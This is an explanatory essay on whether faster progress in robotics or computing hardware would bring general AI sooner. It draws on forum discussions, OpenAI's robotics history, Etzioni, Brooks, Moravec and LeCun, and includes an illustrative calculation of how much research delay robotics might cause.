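# Would faster progress in robotics and hardware bring general AI sooner?

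## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all tasks. No one knows when it will arrive, and forecasters disagree about what would bring it sooner. Two candidates are better robots and better computer chips. Both are called hardware, but evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

In 2026 a final-year undergraduate in mathematics and computer science asked the robotics half of this question on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, two websites where people discuss the risks of AI. The post's original title on LessWrong was *is it unethical to work on robotics capabilities research*. The student was considering a career in the theory of robot learning, especially continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning from experience after initial training. The student worried that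 a method invented for robots might work equally well in an AI with no body, and so bring AGI closer. The post asked whether this was likely and whether AI safety researchers commonly thought so.

The replies on LessWrong disagreed. One commenter answered with a plain yes, arguing that natural selection produced general intelligence by refining a design for perceiving and moving around a physical environment. Someone begged the student to pick another career. Someone else thought abuse of the research very unlikely and told the student that robotics was a chance to do a lot of good, but this didn't address the student's question about the timing of general AI.

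In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel complains that language models do not get better over time as a human employee does, so users are stuck with the abilities the models come with. If roboticists solved that problem for machines that have to adapt to an unfamiliar kitchen, the solution might carry over to office work. It is less clear whether it would also bring AGI sooner. Some people expect continual learning to be very useful for training AI on the job but still think other obstacles will determine when AGI arrives.

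### Two kinds of hardware, two kinds of AGI

Robot hardware means the physical parts of robots, such as motors, joints, hands, sensors and batteries. Computing hardware means the chips, memory, power supply and data centres that developers use to train and run AI. Either can improve without the other. For example, a better mechanical hand does not improve a data centre.

The two do meet inside the robot, which has to carry some of its own computing. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, compares a well-known robot model of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) with one of 7.4 million, nearly a thousand times fewer, that runs on board in real time. Sending the work to a data centre is too slow for the fast loop that corrects a robot's movements, because the round trip averages about 100 milliseconds and the loop has only tens of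 milliseconds to spare.

Roboticists also disagree about whether the body is what holds robots back. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) describes some companies concentrating on the "brain", meaning the software, and others on the body. It lists mechanical hands, which fall far short of human ones, among the enduring limits. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss whether bad bodies or bad brains hold robots back more. One view in the conversation is that brains are the bigger bottleneck, as they arguably were for self-driving cars, but that robot thumbs may lack the dexterity and sense of touch they need. If brains are the bottleneck, faster progress in robot bodies would not do much even for robots.

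"AGI" is also ambiguous. Cognitive AGI covers the work that people do at a computer, while full AGI also includes physical work such as plumbing, nursing and assembling an engine. The gap between the two is currently wide. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence up to late 2025 by more than 100 independent experts, leading systems matched or beat human experts on professional and scientific examinations, but most experts agreed that general-purpose AI could not yet do useful housework through a robot.

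People disagree about how long that gap will last. In *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024), the roboticist Eric Jang expected "disembodied AGI" and "robotic AGI" at roughly the same time, because the engineering problems behind language models and robots looked the same. A discussion in the newsletter Second Thoughts examined a definition of AGI based on knowledge work and the claim that highly capable robots would follow within a few years at most. That claim matters because more than a quarter of US output comes from industries that depend on physical labour, but the newsletter described its own case for it as "all handwaving".

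Some forecasts mix the two kinds. A comment under the EA Forum post *how do i plan my life in a world with rapid ai development* picks apart a question on the forecasting site Metaculus under which an AI had to pass a Turing test, do well on a test of knowledge, write code and put together a complicated model car. The car is a physical task and the rest are not. Better robot hands could bring forward the date on which such a question resolves without making any AI better at thinking. (The commenter had a different complaint, that an AI might pass all four and still be unable to replace a middle manager or a plumber.)

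### What it would mean to bring AGI sooner

An AI timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level. It is usually given as probabilities by year, such as a 20% chance of cognitive AGI by one date and a 50% chance by a later one. One input to such estimates is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that this length doubles about every seven months for software tasks.

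People say an event "shortens timelines" when it makes AGI arrive sooner, which is what the student asked about, but also when it only makes forecasters expect AGI sooner. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, recalled that three years earlier the answer to when robots would enter daily life was "Probably not in my lifetime". A year later it was maybe ten years, and it is now between five and ten, as Rachman and colleagues report. Tan's estimate changed because Tan learned something. An impressive robot can change a forecast in the same way, by showing how far AI has already come, without affecting when AGI arrives.

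That makes the question a counterfactual, a comparison with a world that nobody can observe. For example, using invented dates, AGI might arrive in 2034 in our world. In a second world, identical up to 2026, robotics then advances faster. Faster robotics has brought AGI forward by a year if it arrives there in 2033, and has delayed it if it arrives in 2035. The same comparison works for chips, and the result can differ between cognitive and full AGI.

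The usual qualifier, "all else equal", leaves open whether faster progress in robotics takes people away from other work. A chemist might happen to discover a better battery without anyone giving up other work. Or a thousand researchers might leave language models to work on robots, in which case there is an opportunity cost, economists' term for whatever those people would have done otherwise. A person could consistently hold that the battery brings AGI slightly closer and that moving the researchers delays it. For a single student, the comparison is smaller and depends on what else the student would have worked on and how soon someone else would have made the same discoveries.

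The recent record can't show on its own whether progress in robotics speeds up progress in AI. Makers shipped about 2,500 humanoid robots in 2024, and Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of about 82,000 for 2026. General-purpose AI improved greatly over the same two years. But both would advance together if robots were helping AI, if AI were helping robots, or if something else, such as cheaper chips or a surge in investment, were helping both.

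There are good reasons to think that influence may run the other way, from general AI to robotics. Technologists began to predict a turning point for robots after language models took off in late 2022. TechRadar's *Robots could get a ‘ChatGPT moment’* reports that in October 2026 the head of the robot maker Unitree expected his industry's breakthrough to come from a future OpenAI model. *how frontier ai models could leapfrog* describes a hypothetical robotics lab that uses a newly released general model to build a highly realistic simulated world and train a capable robot inside it, with little new data from real machines. Robots could still influence general AI, now or once there are many more of them, but a chart of robot shipments cannot show this, because AI progress could itself be driving the shipments. The evidence has to concern a mechanism, for example whether training on robot data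 improves a model at anything besides moving robots, or whether money raised for robots ends up paying for chips that other AI developers use.

Computing hardware poses the same difficulty in a milder form. Better models clearly use more computing, but researchers' methods improved over the same years, so it takes some care to separate the two contributions.

### How developers train a general-purpose model

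A general-purpose model is a large model that developers train mainly on text, images and code, without a single use in mind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes its development in stages. Developers first collect a very large number of examples from the internet and clean them, removing duplicates and harmful material. They then pre-train the model, which is a network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. The model produces an output for each example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Over billions or trillions of examples, the network comes to represent patterns that no one programmed into it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

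Post-training makes the resulting model useful. Developers train it further on selected examples of the work they want. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to a good result. The reward may reflect human preferences. In mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check that the answer is right, so the model can practise without a person watching. A similar check is much harder to arrange for a robot.

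Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can get more of it by spending more money or through better price-performance, which is how much computation a dollar buys. Algorithmic progress means better methods that reach the same ability with less compute. The report finds that advances over the past decade came largely from larger training runs. More recently, improvements have increasingly come from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. These methods also use chips, so developers still need computing hardware even if they shift away from ever larger models.

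### How a robot learns a task

A language model learns from text that people have already written for other purposes. A robot needs records that link what its sensors picked up to what its motors did, and *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), a review of the field, notes that no collection of such records is comparable to the internet's stock of text and pictures.

One way to make such records is teleoperation. A person steers a physical robot through the task, perhaps with a special glove or a matching pair of arms, while the system records all the sensor readings and actions (*Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?*, 2026). A model then learns to imitate the record. *RDT2* (2026), a paper on training robots from large datasets, ranks this as the most faithful kind of robot data and also the most expensive. But operators hesitate, move clumsily and sometimes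 fail, and the model may learn these faults too.

Training a robot in simulation is much cheaper than training it in the real world, and nothing gets broken. However, simulators often get friction and the bending of soft objects wrong, so a skill learned in simulation may fail on a real robot. Randomly varying the simulated world's appearance and physics partly solves this problem, because the model cannot rely on any one version of that world.

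Robots can also learn by trial and error on the real machine. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that each attempt uses time, equipment and energy, and often requires a person to stand by and put everything back afterwards. A failed attempt may also damage an object or leave the robot stuck.

*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company Physical Intelligence combined these pieces to train a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The company started with a model that had already learned from images and text, then added tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. Next it gave the model demonstrations of one particular task and let it attempt the task. People labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, and experts sometimes took over by remote control to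 correct a mistake. A second model learned to predict how far the robot was from finishing, and the company used these predictions to mark individual actions as better or worse than expected. The VLA trained on all of this data, good and bad, with the marks attached, and the cycle could then repeat. On some of the hardest tasks, the method more than doubled the rate of completed work and roughly halved failures. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

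So general models already contribute to robots through that core. This is called transfer, which means improvement in one kind of task that comes from training on another. The student asked about transfer in the other direction.

Research also moves at a different pace in the two fields. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* argues that developers can test a new idea for a language model entirely on a computer, but must test a better robot algorithm in real-world trials. Adding chips speeds up the computer tests more than the real-world trials, which have to wait for a robot's arm to move.

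### Where people part ways

Four answers to the question are in circulation.

- Robots take researchers, money and attention away from AI research, so a bigger push in robotics would delay AGI if it did anything.
- General intelligence needs embodiment, a body that senses and acts in the physical world, so better robots would bring it sooner.
- Industrial investment in robots speeds up AI as a whole, by drawing in capital and enlarging the industry that supplies it.
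- Computing power sets the pace, so better chips would bring AGI sooner and better robots would hardly matter.

These views are partly compatible. Someone could think that chips limit AI progress today and that robots will one day build the chip factories. But the views differ on four matters of fact or definition. One is whether chips or good ideas are the scarcer input to AI research. A researcher who leaves for robotics is a real loss if ideas are scarcer, but makes little difference if chips are, because someone else can use the same chips. Another is whether general models learn much from robots or mostly robots learn from general models.

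People also disagree about timing. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), presented as a rough research note, describes a loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. If robots built chip plants and power stations in the same way, they could increase the supply of computing power, but this would bring AGI sooner only if it happened before AGI had arrived by other means. The last disagreement is about whether general intelligence includes the ability to do physical work. If it does, AGI by definition requires capable robots, so progress in robotics affects when it arrives. Otherwise, progress in robotics can bring AGI sooner only by improving some other part of AI.

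## The view that building robots takes time from AI research

In the early 1990s the roboticist Rodney Brooks urged AI researchers to make mobile robots the foundation of their field. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, disagreed in *Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993). He accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents (systems that sense, decide and act) in real environments, but argued that robots were neither necessary nor sufficient for this. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and a program can act in one without a body.

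Etzioni preferred software for two main reasons. Researchers can build programs and experiment on them systematically with relatively little money, effort and expertise. They also avoid many problems that he called "thorny but peripheral". Someone who wants to study planning and chooses a mobile robot has to get its cameras and wheels working first, and that work can end up displacing the research on planning.

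The second reason depends on what intelligence is. If it consists mostly of seeing and moving, as Brooks thought, then work on cameras and wheels is AI research. The point about cost holds either way, because even a researcher who agrees with Brooks can run fewer experiments on robots for the same money.

### The softbot

Etzioni's alternative was the softbot, short for software robot. *Building Softbots for UNIX*, by Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, describes one called Rodney, which worked in UNIX, an operating system that people control by typing commands. Commands that change things, such as the one that compresses a file, served as Rodney's hands, and commands that report things, such as the one that lists the files in a directory, served as its eyes. A user could ask Rodney to display any new bulletin-board message containing the word "bicycle", or to wait until midnight and compress every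 file over 10 megabytes that nobody had changed for more than a week.

The group used Rodney to study planning with incomplete information. Classical planning programs required a complete and correct description of the world. Rodney couldn't have one, because no program can list every file on every machine on the internet, and people keep renaming and deleting files. So Rodney treated statements about the world as true, false or unknown, and could pause planning to run a command that supplied missing information.

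This led to a problem that has little to do with computers. Suppose Rodney has to find the file called "core-dump". A planner that only tries to ensure that some file has this name could rename somebody's research paper. If the next step is to delete core-dump, it will delete the paper. Etzioni and colleagues therefore gave Rodney one kind of goal for finding things out and another for changing things. A robot sent to fetch the red cup could make the same mistake by painting a cup red, but researchers don't need a robot to study the problem.

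Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, put the softbot on the internet, where it received requests such as sending the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University. The softbot had to work out which Mitchell the user meant, and whether to search for the answer or bother the user with a question. Coen (1994), in *Software agents are a testbed for other realms in Core AI*, agreed with Etzioni that software agents were an ideal foundation for AI research but rejected his arguments for them.

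Etzioni was right that computers would be a good place for agents to work. Today's AI agents do much of their work by issuing commands and reading the results, as Rodney did. Etzioni's group wrote logical descriptions of more than forty commands by hand for Rodney, whereas general-purpose models learned commands from text. Cheap experiments helped make language models possible, but developers also needed an enormous supply of data. Robots are at a much bigger disadvantage in data than Etzioni's argument about cost would suggest.

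### Broken tendons and missing data

More chips cannot speed up practice on a physical robot, and the practice wears the robot out. A well-documented example is a robot hand at OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) that training data is "hard and expensive to acquire" on a physical machine, so they trained their models entirely in simulation. A program varied the simulated worlds and made them harder as training went on. According to the technology site VentureBeat, the system had trained for 13,000 simulated years and could unscramble a cube about 20% to 60% of the time. A thousand real hands working day and night would have needed 13 years to get that much practice.

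The physical hand still took a lot of work, and I doubt that anyone working on language models ever needed any of it. The team enlarged a pulley to make the wrist tendon last more than three times as long, and better tensioners made the finger tendons last roughly five to ten times as long. They replaced the electronics in a commercial "smart" cube because the original sensors could register only quarter turns. They also measured how the real joints moved and corrected the simulator to match.

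The planning needed no research, because a standard software library computed which faces to turn. This is close to what Etzioni warned about.

The project did produce a finding of interest outside robotics. Akkaya and colleagues found clear signs that the control model was using its memory to learn during the test itself, which is related to the continual learning that the student on LessWrong wanted to study. Handling the cube is still a research problem. *FINGR* (2026) describes a newer robot system that tracks coded markers on the cube's surface and sometimes has to put the cube down on a table and pick it up again with a different grip.

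In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (*Science Robotics*, 2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg wrote that a person would need about 100,000 years to get through the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported by then held about one year of data. At that rate of collection, a general-purpose robot with a ChatGPT-sized set of robot data would be 100,000 years away.

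Other sources of data don't fill the gap easily. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but exact finger movements are very hard to recover from flat images. Simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips, but its errors matter more when a robot handles objects, because being off by less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass of water.

The figure of 100,000 years is a rough comparison, because an hour of reading and an hour of robot recordings don't contain the same amount of useful information. It is also a poor forecast. Robot developers start from models that have already learned from the internet, so they may need far less robot data than a language model needs text. The rate of collection can also rise. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from package-sorting machines. If the roughly 82,000 humanoids projected for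 2026 each recorded eight hours of work a day, they would produce about 27,000 years of data annually and pass Goldberg's figure in under four years.

The robots would need varied and useful work, though, and most industrial robots repeat the same few movements. Pathak, the head of the robot-software company Skild, expects the first company to deploy robots widely to win, because its robots will generate the data that improves them (Fortune, 2026). The shortage of robot data could therefore shrink quickly once robots are good enough to justify their cost. Until then, a researcher who needs data is much better off with text.

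Goldberg proposes combining learning with older engineering methods, such as explicit geometry and motion planning, to get robots into paid work sooner. According to The Robot Report, roboticists argue heatedly about this, and some would rather just collect more data. If Goldberg is right, robotics takes more time from general AI research than it would otherwise, because a better way to plan a robot arm's path does little to improve a language model.

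### OpenAI's robotics teams

OpenAI has started and stopped robotics research more than once, and its managers have explained why. The company's 2016 research plan included building a robot that could do basic housework, according to 宋's (2026) history on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*. OpenAI's robot hand learned to turn a block in 2018 and a Rubik's cube in 2019. In October 2020 the company decided to stop its robotics research.

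Wojciech Zaremba, the co-founder who had led the team, revealed this on a podcast the following year. The writer gwern posted a transcript in *What could make AI conscious?* Zaremba's main reason was that OpenAI's methods worked extremely well wherever data was plentiful, but in robotics it wasn't. The team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning on data its robots generated. Zaremba had since come to think that pre-training added "IQ points" a hundred times more efficiently, but there was no comparable data to pre-train a robot on.

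Zaremba also thought robotics had too many unsolved problems at once, and he preferred fields with only one or two. Robots probably needed powerful video models, which take far more computing than text models and might be too big to run in real time. He still believed in the team's approach and said that a robotics company would have continued with it. But OpenAI's aim was AGI, and he thought the same people could do more towards that by working on something else.

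OpenAI told VentureBeat that it had refocused its robotics team on other projects because approaches such as reinforcement learning from human feedback led to faster progress. In 2024, chief executive Sam Altman said, "We started robots too early," as quoted in MSPoweruser's *We're advancing way too fast with AI*. *Will ChatGPT-maker OpenAI build robots?* (Dixit, 2024) reports that Altman complained of bad simulators and broken tendons, and that the company had decided to master cognition first and adapt it to bodies later.

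OpenAI's progress on language models did not depend on closing its robotics team. It released GPT-3, an ancestor of ChatGPT, while the team still existed, and ChatGPT about two years after the team closed. The closure may have helped ChatGPT a little, since human feedback became an important part of its training. VentureBeat also suggested a commercial motive for the closure, because robotics is expensive and OpenAI had begun to sell products.

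OpenAI then rebuilt a robotics team in 2024 and worked with the start-up Figure on AI for humanoid robots until Figure left the partnership in February 2025 (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). The job advertisements that followed presented AGI differently from Zaremba. The Decoder's *OpenAI is quietly rebuilding its robotics team* reports that they described general-purpose robots as something that could help push progress towards AGI.

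The company also began collecting its own data. By January 2026 about 100 people were doing this in three shifts at a laboratory in San Francisco, according to a Business Insider investigation cited in 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人* (2026), a Chinese news report. At the end of May Altman announced a hiring drive. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, the team had grown out of a research programme on simulating the world, which had also absorbed the makers of the video generator Sora. This fitted Zaremba's hunch in 2021 that robotics would become easier once video models were good enough.

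In November 2026, less than six months after the hiring drive began, OpenAI disbanded the team. The robotics researchers joined the company's main research group, and the hardware and applied staff joined a larger applications division. The company said it was trying to accelerate robotics, not abandon it. Its researchers had begun the year expecting to build on video models like Sora, but found that general models, including GPT-6 Astra, could control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon, took the change to mean that OpenAI saw robotics as "no longer a special problem".

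If OpenAI is right, the case against specialised robotics research is stronger than Etzioni made it, because research on general models would be the faster route even to good robots. But the company had other reasons to reorganise. It reportedly lost $10.9 billion in a single quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing, and Altman had already told staff to give up "side quests". There is also a technical objection. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*, cites the MIT roboticist Russ Tedrake's point that companies with robots on factory floors gather data about those sites that general datasets can't reproduce.

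OpenAI's statements aren't very consistent evidence. In 2020 the company thought robotics was a detour on the way to AGI, in 2025 it was advertising robotics as a help, and in 2026 it folded robotics into its general research. It may have been right each time, because the value of robotics research depends on how good general models already are. Bob McGrew, who worked on the cube and later became OpenAI's head of research, supports this with a comparison in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. He recalls teaching a robot to play checkers in 2016, which was nowhere near commercial use. Companies can now teach robots to fold laundry in months rather than years, because they can start with models that understand language and images.

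### How long a delay?

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much it would matter if robotics did draw researchers away from general AI. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

If research output grows with the square root of the number of researchers, doubling the researchers raises output by only about 41%. Returns diminish in this way because people duplicate each other's work and pursue the best ideas first. If AGI is six years away at the current pace and 5% of researchers move to robots for the whole period, research slows by about 2.5%, since the square root of 0.95 is about 0.975. The wait then grows from 72 months to just under 74 (72 divided by 0.975), so AGI arrives roughly two months late.

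The estimated delay varies with the assumptions, but not greatly. If output grew in direct proportion to the number of researchers, the delay would be almost four months. If the 5% left for only two of the six years, it would be under three weeks. Job advertisements give a rough idea of what the share might be at one company. *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) reports that David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, said in November 2026 that the company had 15 robotics vacancies out of more than 800. That is about 2%, though vacancies are a poor guide to how many people already work there. Moving 2% of all researchers would cause a delay of about three weeks.

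The same formula can be applied to one student.

If 10,000 people did this research (another invented number) and one of them left for robotics, AGI would arrive two to three hours later. Losing an unusually good researcher would matter more, but the student's choice would still have very little effect on when AGI arrives.

The delay would also disappear if the people who moved to robots made discoveries that raised everyone else's output by just 2.6%. Zaremba had no regrets about the first robotics team and said it had produced plenty of insights for other projects. He didn't say how much those insights were worth, and they would have to be worth more than what the same people would have discovered by working on general AI directly.

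### Would roboticists otherwise work on general AI?

The calculation assumes that everyone who works on robots would otherwise do equally useful research on general AI. This is roughly true for some of them. OpenAI reassigned its robotics researchers in 2020 and again in 2026, and McGrew went from working on a robot hand to running research for the whole company. People who train neural networks can evidently move between robots and language without starting their careers over.

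Much of the robotics workforce has different skills from AI researchers. In 2026, Altman sought engineers in hardware, operations and systems as well as machine learning, according to *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push* (Ticong, 2026). A specialist in tendon-driven fingers wouldn't be much use on a language model, and neither would most of the 100 people who were recording robot data in shifts. When OpenAI broke up the team, it reassigned the hardware staff, but not to its main research group.

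So counting everyone in the robotics industry greatly overstates the loss. If robotics hired as many people as 5% of AI researchers, but only a third of them could and would have worked on general AI, the delay in the example would fall from two months to less than three weeks. Improving robot bodies also takes less from AI research than improving robot brains. A motor designer probably never considered working on language models, whereas a student of robot learning, like the one on LessWrong, might well have.

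### Does the money come from AI budgets?

Robotics and language models do compete for computing within a single company. Shao reports that OpenAI dropped Sora partly to free computing for products closer to its core business, and a robotics team that trains large models needs the same chips. A language-model company can also put money into robotics by investing in another firm. According to 宋, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of language models, invested about 141 million yuan (roughly $20 million) in the stock market listing of the robot maker Unitree, a small sum by the industry's standards.

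Most of the money for robots seems to come from outside AI research. Between Altman's hiring drive and the end of OpenAI's team, the robot maker NEURA announced funding of up to $1.4 billion. Ticong writes that robotics has far more capital than it did when OpenAI left the field in 2020. Some of these investors would have backed language models if there had been no humanoids to fund, but others wanted to own a share of manufacturing or warehouse work and would have bought something else. No one has shown what the split is.

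New money for robotics can still take resources away from general AI if both need something whose supply is hard to expand. 宋 reports that Figure plans to train its robot models on up to 100,000 graphics processors, which developers also use for language models. While these chips are scarce, language-model developers can't use the ones Figure rents. Over several years, Figure's demand might instead encourage chipmakers to build more factories, which would increase the supply of computing that general AI depends on.

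## The view that general intelligence needs a body

Building robots takes time away from AI research only if general AI can be developed without them. Rodney Brooks thought it couldn't, because in his view a machine becomes intelligent by sensing and acting in the physical world. Etzioni wrote his defence of software agents as a reply to Brooks.

### Brooks's robots

When Brooks was building robots at MIT in the 1980s, mainstream AI research rested on the symbol system hypothesis, which holds that intelligence consists of operations on symbols. In one standard exercise, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the programmer describes the scene as a list of facts about boxes, bananas and what is above what. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, pointed out that deciding whether the bananas are rotten might require a completely different description. The programmer therefore does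 much of the thinking by choosing the right facts for the task.

The underlying puzzle, which philosophers call symbol grounding, is what connects the symbol "banana" to bananas if a program only relates it to other symbols. Brooks's answer, the physical grounding hypothesis, was that an intelligent system needs sensors and motors that connect it to the world. He thought a system with these would hardly need traditional symbols, since a robot that can look at a room again doesn't have to keep a description of it up to date.

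Brooks's other argument came from evolution. By his dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. Because evolution took so much longer to produce animals that could move around and stay alive in a changing environment, he inferred that this is the hard part of intelligence, and that language and reason are "rather simple" once an animal can do it. The LessWrong commenter who told the student that robotics research would bring AGI closer gave a short version of this argument.

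Brooks supported this view with his own robots. Earlier machines such as Shakey, from the late 1960s, built a model of the room, planned a route inside the model and then moved. In *A Talk by Rodney Brooks*, he recalled that rival robots computed for 15 minutes, moved a couple of feet and then computed for another 15. He built his in layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors and works by itself, and a new layer can override the ones below without anyone rewriting them.

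In his first robot, Allen, the lowest layer treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from the object that caused it, with nearer objects pushing harder. This alone made Allen sit in the middle of a room and move away when somebody approached. A second layer made the robot wander by picking a random direction about every ten seconds, and a third steered it towards distant places.

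Herbert, a more ambitious robot, went into people's offices at MIT and collected empty soda cans from their desks. Its arm began to move when its wheels stopped turning, and its hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between the fingers. No part of the control system sent another part a signal that it had found a can. If a person handed Herbert a can, the arm would therefore retract with it, although nobody had programmed the robot to take cans from people. A six-legged robot called Genghis walked over rough ground without any central record of where its legs were.

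Brooks objected to a complete central description of the world, but he accepted partial ones. His robot Toto kept a map of the landmarks it had passed, spread across many small processes. Jordanous (2020), in *Intelligence without Representation*, a history of Brooks's 1991 paper of the same name, quotes his later complaint that critics had misread him as rejecting every kind of internal model.

The robots were good evidence that a machine can get around an office without reasoning about it, but much weaker evidence that building such robots leads to general intelligence. Brooks admitted that he could only hope his methods would extend to more sophisticated tasks, and he listed combining more than about a dozen behaviours as an unsolved problem. As his title suggests, an elephant's intelligence is worth studying even though elephants don't play chess. But robots are on the path to AGI only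 if the skills an elephant has, such as perceiving and moving around, are a necessary step towards the abstract reasoning used in chess.

The evolutionary argument doesn't establish that general intelligence needs a body. Natural selection could only build on animals that survived, so finding food and escaping predators had to come before reasoning. Engineers can work on a design that couldn't yet survive on its own. Brooks considered a related objection, that evolution sped up once symbols appeared and AI researchers could therefore start with symbols. He replied that robots relying on symbols performed worse than his did. But he was comparing only robots, so his reply didn't settle how well a machine could reason if it never had to move.

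### Moravec's paradox

Computers have long been good at things that people find hard, such as arithmetic and chess, and bad at things that a toddler does without thinking. This pattern is called Moravec's paradox. In *Robots, After All*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) attributed it to how human brains evolved. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years competing to find food and escape danger, and nobody did long division until very recently. When we do arithmetic, tens of billions of neurons process only one digit per second. If 10 billion of them were rewired as arithmetic circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, the brain would be a million times faster than a 1970s computer.

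Moravec used the eye to estimate how much computing is needed for things people find easy. The retina sends signals about a million regions of an image ten times a second, and a robot needs a few hundred computer instructions to match each signal. That comes to more than a billion instructions per second for a patch of tissue two centimetres across. Scaling up by weight, he estimated about 100 trillion instructions per second for the whole brain, though he called this a risky extrapolation.

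If most of intelligence is perception and movement, roboticists are working on most of the problem. Moravec expected robots to retrace animal evolution, with minds comparable to a lizard's, then a mouse's, a monkey's and finally a human's. He estimated that robots had taken about 20 years to cover what took evolution 200 million years, so the remaining 350 million might take about 35. Robots would then reach human level around 2038, with abstract reasoning arriving in the last generation.

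AI has not developed bodily skills before abstract ones. Moravec thought that a robot able to do almost any simple chore, with a mind like a lizard's, might exist by 2020. Machines were proving theorems before anyone had built such a robot. Moravec's paradox was already evidence against the idea that abstract ability depends on bodily ability, because it describes machines that do well at abstract tasks but can barely see.

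Moravec's explanation also gives little support to the view that better robot bodies would bring general AI sooner. He thought engineers could already build bodies good enough for manual work, but that robots lacked computing power. In his account, robots improved in the 1990s because the computers available to them went from 1 million instructions per second to 1,000 million. If he is right, better chips should help more than better hands, even in robotics.

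### Three different claims

"Intelligence needs a body" can mean at least three things, which make different predictions about an AI trained without one.

The view that general intelligence needs a body can mean that intelligence consists partly of bodily skill. On this reading, catching a glass as it slides off a table is itself an intelligent act, whether or not it helps anyone think. An AI without a body could outdo every living mathematician and still lack part of general intelligence. Its success in mathematics would not count against the claim, because the claim is about what the word "general" should cover.

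A stronger claim is that a mind can only develop through a body. Brooks held something like this, and his *Intelligence Without Reason* describes a 1948 paper in which Alan Turing considered it for one ability. Turing imagined a thinking machine with cameras, microphones and loudspeakers. He suspected that learning languages would depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible", and recommended games and codebreaking because they need little contact with the outside world. If minds develop only through bodies, an AI without one should be limited in abstract work as well as in physical tasks such as housework.

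The most modest claim is that a body supplies data that text lacks. For example, people rarely write down how hard they grip a wet glass. If this claim is right, a model trained on text should fail mainly where people have written little, and it should fail less if it gets the missing information from photographs, video, simulation or another body.

These claims also have different implications for robotics. If minds develop only through bodies, progress in robotics could largely determine when even cognitive AGI arrives. If a body is only a source of data, the importance of robots depends on how useful their data is compared with data from other sources.

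### World models

Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, is the best-known critic of language models today. He ran AI research at Meta for 12 years and left after the company spent 2025 trying to catch up with rivals on language models. His new company, AMI Labs, raised over $1 billion to pursue a different approach. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he told an audience in April that current systems fool people by handling language well but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He called the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". In a Paris talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he advised researchers, "Don't Work on LLMs" (large language models).

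LeCun wants to build world models, which predict how a possible action would change the current state of the world. A robot about to pull a plate from the bottom of a stack could use one to predict that the other plates would fall, and then choose a different plate. He argues that AI agents can't act safely without this ability, and that almost none have it.

The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026) explains why LeCun doesn't simply apply the method behind language models to video. A language model can score every word in its vocabulary as a possible next word. When a camera pans across a room, nobody can list every possible next picture, and a system trained to predict each pixel produces a blurry average. AMI's method, called JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture), learns an abstract summary of the scene and predicts the next summary. If someone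 drops a bottle, the system should predict that it will fall and perhaps splash, but not where each droplet will go. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, LeCun says that AMI's video models can already flag physically impossible events.

LeCun argues that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, because a young child takes in more data through sight than a large language model gets from text. IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes, which is nearly all the text on the public internet. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes per second through the optic nerve, or about 115 terabytes in total.

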